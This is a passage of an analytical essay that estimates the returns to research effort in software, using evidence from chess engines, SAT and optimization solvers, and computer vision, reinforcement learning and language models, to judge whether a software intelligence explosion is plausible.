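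- On the new hardware, how much more computing does the old engine need to match the new one? This measures the same improvement plus any adaptation to faster machines.

Christiano wanted the answer so he could predict what a massive increase in software research would achieve. Such an increase would bring better software, but it would not by itself bring the faster computers that programmers adapt to.

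Hippke's tests come close to this design for the period of the Stockfish data. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computing to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with one thirtieth of the computing. The two factors are almost the same, which suggests that adaptation played little part in those eight years. But the second comparison rests on only ten games, and hardware changed much less in that period than over the history of computer chess.

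Evidence from longer periods is less consistent. In Hippke's test, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, while searching one 800th as many positions per move. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), from a forum for chess programmers, discusses a test in which the 2005 engine Fruit 2.1 had 1,000 times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish and still lost heavily. Fruit is newer than Rebel, so one would expect it to need a smaller advantage to match Stockfish. One possible explanation is that Hippke slowed Stockfish down, whereas the Fruit test gave the old engine extra time, which old engines may use poorly because their programmers never had that much to work with. The tests differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

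Modern chess software also plays much better than older software on old machines. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 processor on sale in 1994, three years before Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, beat him.

Other studies estimate what share of the total gain in playing strength came from hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) report in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Adamczewski (2022) found hardware roughly twice as important as software. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, also attributed two-thirds of the gain to hardware, based on tests of the engine Crafty that covered 15 years of progress. Hippke's estimate of hardware's share was 30–50% over the eight years of Stockfish versions, and only 23% over the 25 years since Rebel 6. The estimates differ partly because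 each increase in computing adds less Elo than the last, so hardware's share depends on the period and on which engine receives the faster machine.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength among the programs it covers. That figure does not separate the effect of computing power from that of better software, because software improved over the same decades and the programs with the most computing power were mostly also the newest. None of these shares gives a value for r, which depends on how fast software improves on fixed hardware in response to research effort.

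### What the number of tests measures

Even if nearly all of Stockfish's gain came from better software, its developers may have needed faster computers to achieve it. In the forum thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, bob and syzygy argue about this. Bob argues that faster hardware made software improvements feasible that would not have been before. Syzygy points out that faster hardware let programmers tune their engines in extremely fast games. Such a game on a new machine involves as much computing as a game at normal speed on a machine 20 years older, which would help explain why modern engines do so well on old hardware.

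The effort series itself depends on hardware, because each completed test requires both a developer's idea and computing donated by volunteers to play the games. Either can limit the number of tests. Hippke found that a good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. The number of tests grew about five- or sixfold over a period of that length. A fixed group of volunteers who replaced their machines at that pace could therefore have supplied the whole increase, as long as the average test did not need more games.

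Progress probably did need more effort than a count of tests suggests. Chance decides many games, so a test needs about four times as many games to detect a gain half as large. As the easy improvements run out, the remaining gains are smaller and each test takes more computing, which the count does not include. The count also gives equal weight to a new idea and a small change to a number in the program, although the first may take weeks of thought and the second a minute.

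The chess estimate of r describes what happens when ideas and the computing to test them grow together. The r for skilled thinking time alone could be higher or lower. If developers' thinking time grew by only 10% a year while tests grew by 23%, r per unit of thinking time would be about 1.9, but much of that return would come from the growth in computing. If computing stayed fixed, extra ideas would have to be tested on the same machines. If doubling only the number of ideas raised useful testing by a factor of 1.4, the r for ideas alone would be half the fitted value, or about 0.41. The fixed-computing case is closer to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems supply many more ideas on a fixed stock of hardware. More efficient engines would offset part of the shortage of computing, since they can play games of the same quality in less time.

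Progress may also drive testing. Volunteers may donate more computing, and developers may submit more ideas, when Stockfish seems about to improve. The number of tests would then rise with progress even if testing had little effect on progress. Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changes effort but affects progress in no other way. A fall in electricity prices that led volunteers to leave their machines running might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none with enough data and a convincing enough justification. They say the resulting error could make progress look more or less sensitive to effort than it is, and that correcting it might overturn their finding that the number of tests matters at all.

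## SAT solvers and linear programming: one average growth rate each

Computer chess has hundreds of measurements, but for SAT solvers and linear programming Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate each. They took each rate from a benchmark study of solvers about twenty years apart and compared it with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Neither benchmark study was designed to estimate r, and the SAT study did not measure a rate of improvement. Much of the uncertainty comes from converting the benchmark results into a doubling time.

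### A contest between old and new SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested whether better hardware or better algorithms had done more to improve SAT solving. They ran three modern solvers on a computer from 1999, with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and three old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems, which came from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

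Fichte and colleagues also ran each team on the other computer. The number of problems solved, out of 200, was:

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. Between them, the solvers in each group solved 124 different problems. Fichte and colleagues saw no clear winner and concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They warned that the result might not hold for other problems or solvers.

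The study counts a problem as unsolved if a solver could not finish it in 900 seconds, so it has no figure for how much faster the new solvers are. Such a figure would also depend heavily on which old solver was used for comparison. Twenty years of better hardware raised the number of problems siege solved from 37 to 93, but raised Grasp's only from 73 to 76. Grasp might need an enormous amount of extra computing to solve 106 problems, as Glucose did on the old computer.

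The choice of problems could bias the result in either direction. Fichte and colleagues left out many recent competition problems because they were too large for the 1999 computer, and new solvers may have their biggest advantage on those. But developers had often used the chosen set to tune their solvers, which favours the newer ones.

### Old and new optimization solvers on one computer

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the running times of old and new solvers on the same modern computer. The old solvers were versions of three commercial products, CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK, from 2000 to 2003. The new ones were later versions of the same products, plus Gurobi and COPT. For each problem, the paper compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, since no product is best at everything.

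The tests covered linear programs and also mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses a company builds. Mixed-integer programs are much harder, and solvers typically handle them by solving a long series of linear programs.

Given a day per problem, both generations of solvers solved 56 of the 60 linear programs and 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs. The new solvers were on average about 9 times as fast on those linear programs and about 50 times as fast on those mixed-integer programs.

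The averages leave out every problem that the old solvers could not finish. This matters little for linear programs, because the old solvers could solve nearly all of them with enough time and memory, but it matters a great deal for mixed-integer programs. In the most recent collection of test problems, 149 of 240 could not be solved by any old solver, even with a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

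Koch and colleagues considered including these problems by counting the old solvers as finished at the time limit, but the result then depends on the limit. The average speed-up for that collection is 37-fold with a limit of one hour, 335-fold with a limit of one day, and 8,125-fold if each failure counts as a hundred days. They therefore preferred to report the 50-fold speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

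They also listed reasons even the 50-fold figure might be too high. Problems tend to enter test collections because they are difficult, and speed-ups are usually largest on difficult problems. Companies had also tuned their recent solvers on these collections.

### From benchmark results to doubling times

For linear programming, a ninefold gain over 20 years is 3.17 doublings (log₂ 9), or one every 6.3 years.

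Erdil and colleagues had no measured overall gain for SAT solvers, so they assumed a growth rate. Fichte and colleagues' abstract states that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware, and under Moore's law hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. Erdil and colleagues therefore assumed that SAT solvers also doubled in efficiency every two years from 1997 to 2018, which implies a total gain of about 1,400-fold.

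The contest allows a more direct estimate of the efficiency gain. New solvers on an old computer tied with old solvers on a new computer at 124 problems, so at that level of performance the new solvers need less computing by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of the two computers' speeds.

Moore's law implies about 1,000 times as many transistors on a chip after twenty years, but a given program doesn't necessarily run faster by the same ratio. Chip makers used many of the extra transistors to add processor cores, and Fichte and colleagues tested only solvers that use one core at a time. Koch and colleagues compared a similar pair of computers, an 870 MHz Pentium III and a desktop with a recent Intel processor, and found that the same version of CPLEX ran about 20 times as fast on the newer one. The ratio for individual problems ranged from about 7, with the newer computer fully loaded,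 to more than 45.

Adjusting the 20-fold figure for the clock speeds of Fichte and colleagues' computers gives a ratio of about 24. SAT solvers would then have doubled in efficiency every 4.4 years, less than half as fast as Erdil and colleagues assumed. This estimate is rough because clock speed is an imperfect measure of hardware performance, and SAT solvers also depend heavily on memory.

The gain may also have been much larger on modern hardware. On the 2019 computer, the new solvers solved an average of 191 problems and the old ones 80. Nobody knows how much more computing the old solvers would need to reach 191. Fichte and colleagues suspect that some recent solvers do poorly on the old computer partly because their developers tuned them for modern machines. MapleSat won a competition in 2019, but on the 1999 computer it solved fewer problems than the 84 solved by MiniSat, a solver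 from 2008. So a two-year doubling time could be about right for modern hardware, but the contest provides no evidence for that specific figure.

### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting distinct authors on papers labelled "boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming" in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. Because they had so little data, they relied on Bayesian updating.

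For SAT solvers, the median estimate of r is 3.54, with a 90% range from 1.28 to 6.90. This is the paper's only software estimate whose whole range lies above one. For linear programming, the median is 1.08 and the range runs from 0.25 to 3.10, so the data give little indication of whether r is above or below one.

The median estimate of λ for SAT solvers is surprisingly high, at 2.1. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress more than four times as fast, whereas duplicated work would put λ below one. The high values of λ also narrow the range for r by keeping r close to the growth-rate ratio, so someone who expects a lot of duplication should be less certain that r is above 1.28.

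### Recalculating the ratios

Erdil and colleagues do not state how fast the number of authors grew, but their growth-rate ratios imply it. A doubling every two years is a growth rate of 34.7% a year (ln 2 / 2, with continuous compounding). Dividing this by the SAT ratio of 4.17 gives a growth rate of about 8.3% a year for SAT authors. The same calculation for linear programming, with a ratio of 1.51, gives about 7.3%. With these rates, it is easy to see how much the ratio depends on the efficiency figure:

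| Field and assumption | Doubling time of efficiency | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, following Moore's law | 2 years | 4.2 |
| SAT, half as fast | 4 years | 2.1 |
| SAT, 24-fold gain in 20 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 |
| Linear programs, 9-fold gain | 6.3 years | 1.5 |
| Mixed-integer programs, 50-fold gain | 3.5 years | 2.7 |
| Mixed-integer programs, unsolved counted as one day | 2.4 years | 4.0 |
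| Mixed-integer programs, unsolved counted as 100 days | 1.5 years | 6.2 |

The rows for mixed-integer programs are based on the assumption that the number of people working on these programs grew as fast as the number of authors writing about linear programming.

A four-year doubling time would halve the SAT ratio and probably put the bottom of its 90% range below one. Halving the published range gives 0.64 to 3.4, although repeating the Bayesian calculation would not halve it exactly. The ratio itself would still be above one, at 1.2, even if one computer were only 7 times as fast as the other. SAT solving therefore still looks like a field with fairly high returns, but the claim that its whole range is above one relies on Moore's law.

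For mixed-integer programs, the ratio ranges from 2.7 to 6.2, depending on how one treats unsolved problems. The underlying speed-ups differ by a factor of 160, but the ratio varies much less because it depends on the logarithm of the speed-up. All of these ratios are well above the one for linear programming, although the same companies developed both kinds of solver and often sell them as one product. The result for "linear programming" therefore depends on which of the product's tasks one measures.

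The ninefold gain for linear programs may overstate the improvement in efficiency. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. Solving a problem in half the time on twice as many cores takes the same amount of computing. If the extra cores accounted for a factor of two, the remaining gain would be 4.5-fold and the ratio would fall to about 1.0. This lower ratio would be the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of hardware is fixed.

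### A slowdown in linear programming

Linear programming improved much faster before the period that Koch and colleagues studied. They cite an earlier study by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi. It found that algorithms became about a thousand times as fast between 1987 and 2001, a growth rate of about 49% a year, compared with 11% in the following two decades.

A slowdown of this kind tends to make the growth-rate ratio too high, as it did in chess. The Jones law allows a rough correction, because it implies that the gain in A^β in each period is proportional to the sum of E^λ over that period, where A is efficiency and E is effort. The correction assumes that efficiency was 1 in 1987, 1,000 in 2001 and 9,000 twenty years later, and that effort grew by 7.3% a year throughout. If λ is 1, β is about 0.83 and r is 1.2. If λ is 0.4, as in the chess estimate,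 β is about 0.54 and r is 0.7. The estimate of r is above 1 only if λ is above about two thirds.

These figures are only illustrative, because the thousandfold gain is a round number for one product, CPLEX, on a different set of problems, and the growth of effort before 1998 is a guess. But they show how one earlier measurement can move an estimate from above the threshold to below it.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a much better record in linear programming, where steady gains outpaced Moore's law for 21 years. If efficiency doubled at least every two years and effort grew by 7.3% a year, the ratio would be at least 4.8, three times the figure based on Koch and colleagues. The paper notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. It also notes that the time limit probably made the older solvers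 look better than they were, which would make the estimate too low.

Koch and colleagues also see signs of diminishing returns. In their experience, each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last, although every release still brings significant improvements. Progress may have sped up since their tests. As far as they knew, no leading solver used graphics processors in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports continuing gains from using them for linear programs. These gains come partly from adapting software to new hardware, so they might not continue if the hardware stayed the same.

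### Whose work the author counts include

All the solvers in Koch and colleagues' comparison are commercial products. GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022), a blog post by a company that sells optimization software, describes the field as dominated by firms that specialize in improving the algorithms. Engineers at these firms do not need to publish their work, and Koch and colleagues could not say exactly which features each company had added. Counting authors therefore misses much of the work that made the solvers faster.

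The count probably also includes many people who did nothing to make solvers faster, because a paper that uses linear programming to plan bus routes can carry the same topic label as a paper on a better algorithm.

Omitting relevant people or counting irrelevant ones affects r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from the true effort. If effort at the solver companies grew by 4% a year, the ratio for linear programming would be 2.7. If it grew by 12%, the ratio would be 0.9. The ratio would be at the threshold if effort grew by 11% a year, not far above the 7.3% for authors. A record of staff numbers at the main solver companies would therefore be more useful than a better count of papers.

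The problem is smaller for SAT solvers, because the leading ones are mostly open-source programs by academics who also publish. But it is unclear how broadly to count researchers, since only a few small teams write the solvers that win competitions, while drawing on ideas from a much larger group. With efficiency doubling every four years, effort would have to grow by 17% a year, twice as fast as the number of authors, to bring the ratio down to one.

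### An estimate for algorithms in general

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a much broader estimate. It divides 28% a year, a typical rate of improvement across many kinds of algorithm, by about 7% a year, the growth in the number of people trained or employed in computing. This gives an r of about 4.

The 28% comes from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which collected the history of 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson compared how the number of steps grows with problem size in the worst case, without running the algorithms. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered that growth rate.

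Under this measure, the size of an improvement depends on the size of the problem. Suppose a new algorithm reduces the number of steps from n² to n × log₂ n. This is a 100-fold improvement for a problem of size 1,000 and a 50,000-fold improvement for one of size one million. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size 1,000, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion.

Forethought used the rate for problems of size one billion because AI involves very large datasets. With the same 7% growth in effort and both rates converted to doublings, r is about 0.9 for problems of size 1,000, 2.1 for one million and 3.6 for one billion. (Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4 because it ignores compounding.) The same discoveries can therefore give an r below or above the threshold, depending on the problem size. A large problem size is a reasonable choice for AI, but it gives the highest of the three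 estimates.

Improvement rates also varied widely around the median. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm, so its average annual rate reflects a few large jumps rather than steady progress. A smaller share of families improved in later decades than in the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have reached the best possible asymptotic complexity, in which case further effort could not improve them by this measure.

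The measure of effort is even weaker. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programming jobs rose about 12-fold, while computer science degrees rose about 25-fold at the bachelor's level and 20-fold at the master's level. Most programmers do not design new algorithms for textbook problems, and there is no reason to think the number who do grew at the same rate. The period also starts too late for some of the algorithms, which date from the 1940s. Forethought calls the assumptions "questionable" and advises treating the result with great caution. It also considers the estimates for SAT solvers and linear programming less relevant to advanced AI than those for computer vision.

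### SAT solvers improved by AI agents

Until recently, counting people was a sensible way to measure effort in SAT solving, because people did all the research. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents did much of the research. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one agent based on Anthropic's Claude planned changes, and another wrote the code. The system then checked the new solver for errors and tested it on the 2024 competition problems, using 800 processor nodes.

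After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had not seen. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. On the same computers, the human-designed solvers that had won gold and silver in 2025 solved 334 and 331.

Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents could combine the strengths of the five original solvers, and slower after that. This resembles diminishing returns in human research, but it does not yield a value for r. Yu and colleagues measured average running time with a penalty for unsolved problems, which does not translate directly into a gain in efficiency. The agents also started from nearly three decades of human work and relied on initial rules that people had written for them, and they did consistently worse without those rules.

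Other groups have used language models on parts of SAT solvers. *SolSearch* (2025) reports an 11% better score for Z3, a solver that software engineers often use. This score also includes a penalty for unsolved problems. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a system that rewrites the rules a solver uses to guide its search. The system beat leading solvers on several sets of problems. Its developers first had to divide their solver into separate parts so that the model could work on them more easily.

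None of this affects the published estimate, whose data end in 2018, but it will distort any update that measures research effort by counting authors. The SATLUTION paper adds four people to the count, however many cycles the agents run. Suppose the number of authors keeps growing by 8.3% a year while total research effort, including the work of AI agents, grows by 20%. If efficiency doubles every two years, dividing its growth rate by that of authors still gives a ratio of 4.2, but dividing by the growth rate of total effort gives only 1.7. To measure total effort, researchers would have to record how much the agents work and how much computing their tests use, then decide how many hours of human research each is worth.

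## Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models: effort counted in publications

The evidence for AI software, like that for SAT solvers and linear programming, consists of one average rate of progress per field, compared with the growth in the number of researchers or papers. These estimates matter more to many forecasters because they concern AI software itself. Efficiency doubled in less than a year in all three AI fields, whereas the solvers took two years or more.

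### Measuring efficiency in computer vision

The usual test in computer vision is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu gathered the results of 124 image classifiers, together with each one's year, its number of training images and an estimate of the computing that its training took. They then fitted a formula that predicts accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly at its first guess. Leaving out random error, it reads:

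accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = a + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training computing)

D = b + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between zero and one, and a and b are constants. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a classifier needs both enough computing and enough data to do well. The year stands in for the quality of the algorithms, which nobody can observe directly. If a classifier from 2018 is more accurate than one from 2015 that used the same computing and number of images, the difference in the formula comes from three years of better algorithms.

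Each year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C, as much as multiplying the computing by 2.8 would, since e^(0.159/0.154) is 2.8. This is equivalent to doubling the computing about every eight months, close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu report as their main result. The yearly gain in D is too small to distinguish from zero, so algorithms improved mainly by using computing more efficiently and hardly at all by using images more efficiently.

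Hernandez and Brown had used a more direct method two years earlier, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source classifiers and measured how much computing it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that made deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) the leading approach in the field. The amount had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months.

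Erdil and Besiroglu object that this result depends on the target. Old classifiers can reach an easy target with some extra computing, so better algorithms seem to matter little. The same classifiers may never reach a hard target with any amount of computing, so better algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of target can change the measured pace of progress about tenfold.

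Their own formula avoids having to choose a target because it assumes that a year of better algorithms saves the same proportion of computing at every level of accuracy. The fixed-target results call that assumption into question.

### From nine months to an estimate of r

To measure effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the distinct authors of papers that the OpenAlex database labels with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Their results imply that this number grew by about 64% a year with continuous compounding, or 89% from one year to the next. Efficiency grew by 92% a year, also with continuous compounding. The ratio of efficiency growth to author growth is therefore 1.45. The Bayesian median for r is 1.44, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42.

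This range takes the nine-month doubling time as given, although the 95% interval for that figure runs from 4 to 25 months. With the same growth in effort, the ratio changes as follows:

| Doubling time of efficiency in computer vision | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| 4 months (fast end of the interval) | 3.3 |
| 9 months (central estimate) | 1.45 |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 0.82 |
| 25 months (slow end of the interval) | 0.52 |

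The ratio is above one only if efficiency doubled every 13 months or faster. If the uncertainty about the doubling time is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that doubling took longer. Uncertainty about efficiency alone spreads the ratio over a factor of six, while the published range spans a factor of three.

The count of authors may also overstate the growth in research effort. Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, but most did within several years, and those who switched from other methods are counted as new effort. If the number of people working on image recognition by any method grew by only 30% a year, the ratio would be 3.1.

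Ho and Whitfill repeated the analysis in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. They kept the two topic labels but counted papers, so that more productive researchers count for more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates and lists Ho and Whitfill's r for computer vision as 1.26, with a range from 0.73 to 2.09. It also lists a third estimate based on computer vision, from Davidson and Houlden (2025), of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The three central values are fairly close, but all three ranges extend below one.

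*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) measures effort more finely than a count of authors does, since such a count leaves out computing. It uses machine learning to estimate researchers' skill from their papers, and it treats computing as a separate input. Its data cover all the papers on two popular vision tasks. The results support the view that deep learning makes research more dependent on computing.

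### Reinforcement learning: less practice for the same score

Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning measures how little practice a program needs to reach a given level of performance. A program that reaches a certain score in a video game after five million frames is twice as efficient as one that needs ten million, even if it uses more computing per frame. Dorner (2021) compared algorithms this way in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. Erdil and colleagues took from that paper a doubling time for sample efficiency of 11 months for 2015 to 2019.

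Research effort here is the number of people who wrote papers with the single label "reinforcement learning". The ratio of 1.66 implies that this number grew by about 46% a year with continuous compounding, or 58% from one year to the next. The Bayesian median for r is 1.58, with a 90% range from 0.46 to 3.67.

The slower growth in effort may partly reflect the choice of label. Without the extra condition "deep learning", people who used older methods count from the start, so effort starts from a larger base. If Erdil and colleagues had defined reinforcement learning as narrowly as computer vision, effort would probably have appeared to grow faster and r would have been lower.

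The ends of the range for reinforcement learning differ by a factor of eight, mostly because the record is short. Efficiency rose only about 20-fold in four years, so an unusually fast or slow start has much more influence on the average than in computer vision. The noiseless version of the Jones law shows by how much:

| Assumed λ | Starting pace of progress, relative to its long-run pace | r for computer vision | r for reinforcement learning |
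|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three times as fast | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | One third as fast | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | Three times as fast | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | One third as fast | 2.3 | 4.0 |

If λ is 0.4, the value for chess, r is uncertain by a factor of more than two even with ten years of computer vision data. As with SAT solvers, the published ranges rely on high values of λ, with medians of 1.4 for computer vision and 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the exponents is still informative when the exponents themselves are not, which is reasonable for a long record but less so for one of four years.

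### Language models: the range that lies above one

The efficiency figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computing it took to predict text equally well. According to Tadepalli's summary, this amount halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. People usually round the gain to threefold per year.

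Ho and Whitfill compare this with the number of papers that OpenAlex labels with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Their median estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. Of the three AI fields, only language models have a range entirely above one, and their median is higher than that for computer vision.

If efficiency tripled every year and the median estimate of r is close to the ratio of efficiency growth to paper growth, as it was in computer vision, the number of papers grew by about 58% a year with continuous compounding. r is then above one if efficiency grew at least 1.8-fold a year, which is almost exactly the slow end of the original interval, a halving every 14.3 months.

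The interval has since widened. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in February 2026 by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year after a data update, with the same central value. These limits correspond to r values of 0.7 and 7.2, so the range for r lies above one only if one treats the threefold gain as exact.

In the article, Ho also acknowledges a more basic problem with the 2024 study, which let software quality depend only on the date, as if every company had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, Ho's co-author on the later paper-count estimate, has argued that this assumption could make the measured growth rate up to nine times too high. In that extreme case, r would be about 0.2. The assumption could also have made the measured rate too low.

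### What newer measurements would do to r

The threefold gain covers the years up to 2023, and most of the more recent measurements are higher. These newer measurements use one of two methods. The first is to pick a level of capability, find later models that reached it with less training compute, and measure how quickly the compute required fell. The second is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for computer vision.

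*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI gives the paper's main result as a sixfold gain per year and the result of its direct comparisons between models as tenfold. Scher (2025) relied on direct comparisons and reached an overall judgement of 20-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and their central rate is about 3.6-fold.

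Two other estimates are lower. Experiments with older and newer designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for the largest training runs, but much less for small ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running finished models, using ones that anyone can download, to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. It finds a 3.2-fold gain per year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

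The table shows the value of r that each efficiency rate would imply if effort grew by 58% a year, as the count of papers suggests. The ranges come from those given for the efficiency rates, so they leave out uncertainty about effort.

| Source of the efficiency rate | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.9 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, largest runs | 2.2 | 1.4 |
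| *The Price of Progress*, cost of running models | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.3) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.6 (2 to 37) | 2.2 (1.2 to 6.2) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 (2 to 50) | 3.1 (1.2 to 6.7) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparisons | 10 (2 to 400) | 4.0 (1.2 to 10.3) |
| Scher | 20 (2 to 200) | 5.2 (1.2 to 9.1) |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | 4.0 (1.2 to 6.7) |
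| Tadepalli, weighted average in October 2026 | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.6 (0.7 to 3.5) |

Every central value in the table is above one. Moving from a threefold to a tenfold gain per year would only about double r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Epoch AI's article instead predicts that r would rise several-fold.

The last two rows differ so much partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI's guess includes post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running models and splits the other half equally among three measurements of training efficiency, which mostly cover the decade after 2012. One is the nine-month figure for computer vision. Another counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, which come to 9% a year. The average is therefore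 weak evidence of how fast training has become more efficient since 2023. Gundlach, the first author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, points out that both that study and the 2024 one stop in the first half of 2023 and so exclude later advances such as reinforcement learning for language models.

### Why the recent rates are fragile

Direct comparisons rely on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year. Epoch AI uses this example to show how badly the method can fail, and prefers the median of many such comparisons to any single one.

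A comparison over a longer period gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores far higher than GPT-3 (2020) on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same amount of computing to train. Epoch AI uses the scores of OpenAI's models on this test to estimate a gain of two- to fivefold a year, which corresponds to an r between 1.2 and 2.8.

Test scores can also rise faster than usefulness, because companies train their models on material that resembles the tests. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, also creates apparent progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model BERT's ability and took about 3% as much computing to train. Efficiency measurements normally count only the computing for the small model, although it could not exist without the large one.

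According to a discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources needed to reach a given level of ability, because reasoning models do much of their computing while answering. Ho and Berg (2025) put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. This gain was a single step, so its contribution to the yearly rate depends on the number of years it is spread over. Over one year, it would account for all of Epoch AI's tenfold yearly rate, while over five years it would contribute only 1.6-fold a year.

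The table also divides recent progress by an older growth rate of effort. According to Epoch AI's article, progress may have sped up since post-training became important. If so, the threefold and tenfold rates could both be right for their own periods, and the tenfold rate should be compared with the growth of effort in the same recent years, when the leading companies were hiring very quickly. If effort grew by 100% a year with continuous compounding, or 2.7-fold, a tenfold gain would imply an r of 2.3, much closer to the original estimate than to 4.0.

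### Ideas that cross between fields

AI fields borrow ideas from one another, so counting publications by topic omits some of the research that contributes to each field's progress. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass through a very deep network. Ho and Whitfill note that this technique owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers does not include that work. Ideas have also moved from language research to vision. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, began as a system for translation, and vision researchers later adapted it to classify images.

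Leaving out computer vision papers has a fairly small effect on r for language models and, if anything, makes it too high. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the omitted effort grew. If Ho and Whitfill kept the nine-month doubling time for efficiency, their lower estimate for computer vision suggests that papers in that field increased by about 73% a year with continuous compounding, compared with 58% for language papers. A combined count would grow at a rate between the two and give an r for language models of between 1.5 and 1.9.

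Leaving out slower-growing fields would have the opposite effect. Language models also draw on statistics, numerical computing and programming tool design, all of which are older and larger fields. If total relevant effort grew by only 35% a year, r would be 3.1. Ho and Whitfill see no good way to set the boundary, because most papers in a neighbouring field have nothing to do with language models, and nobody knows which ones to include.

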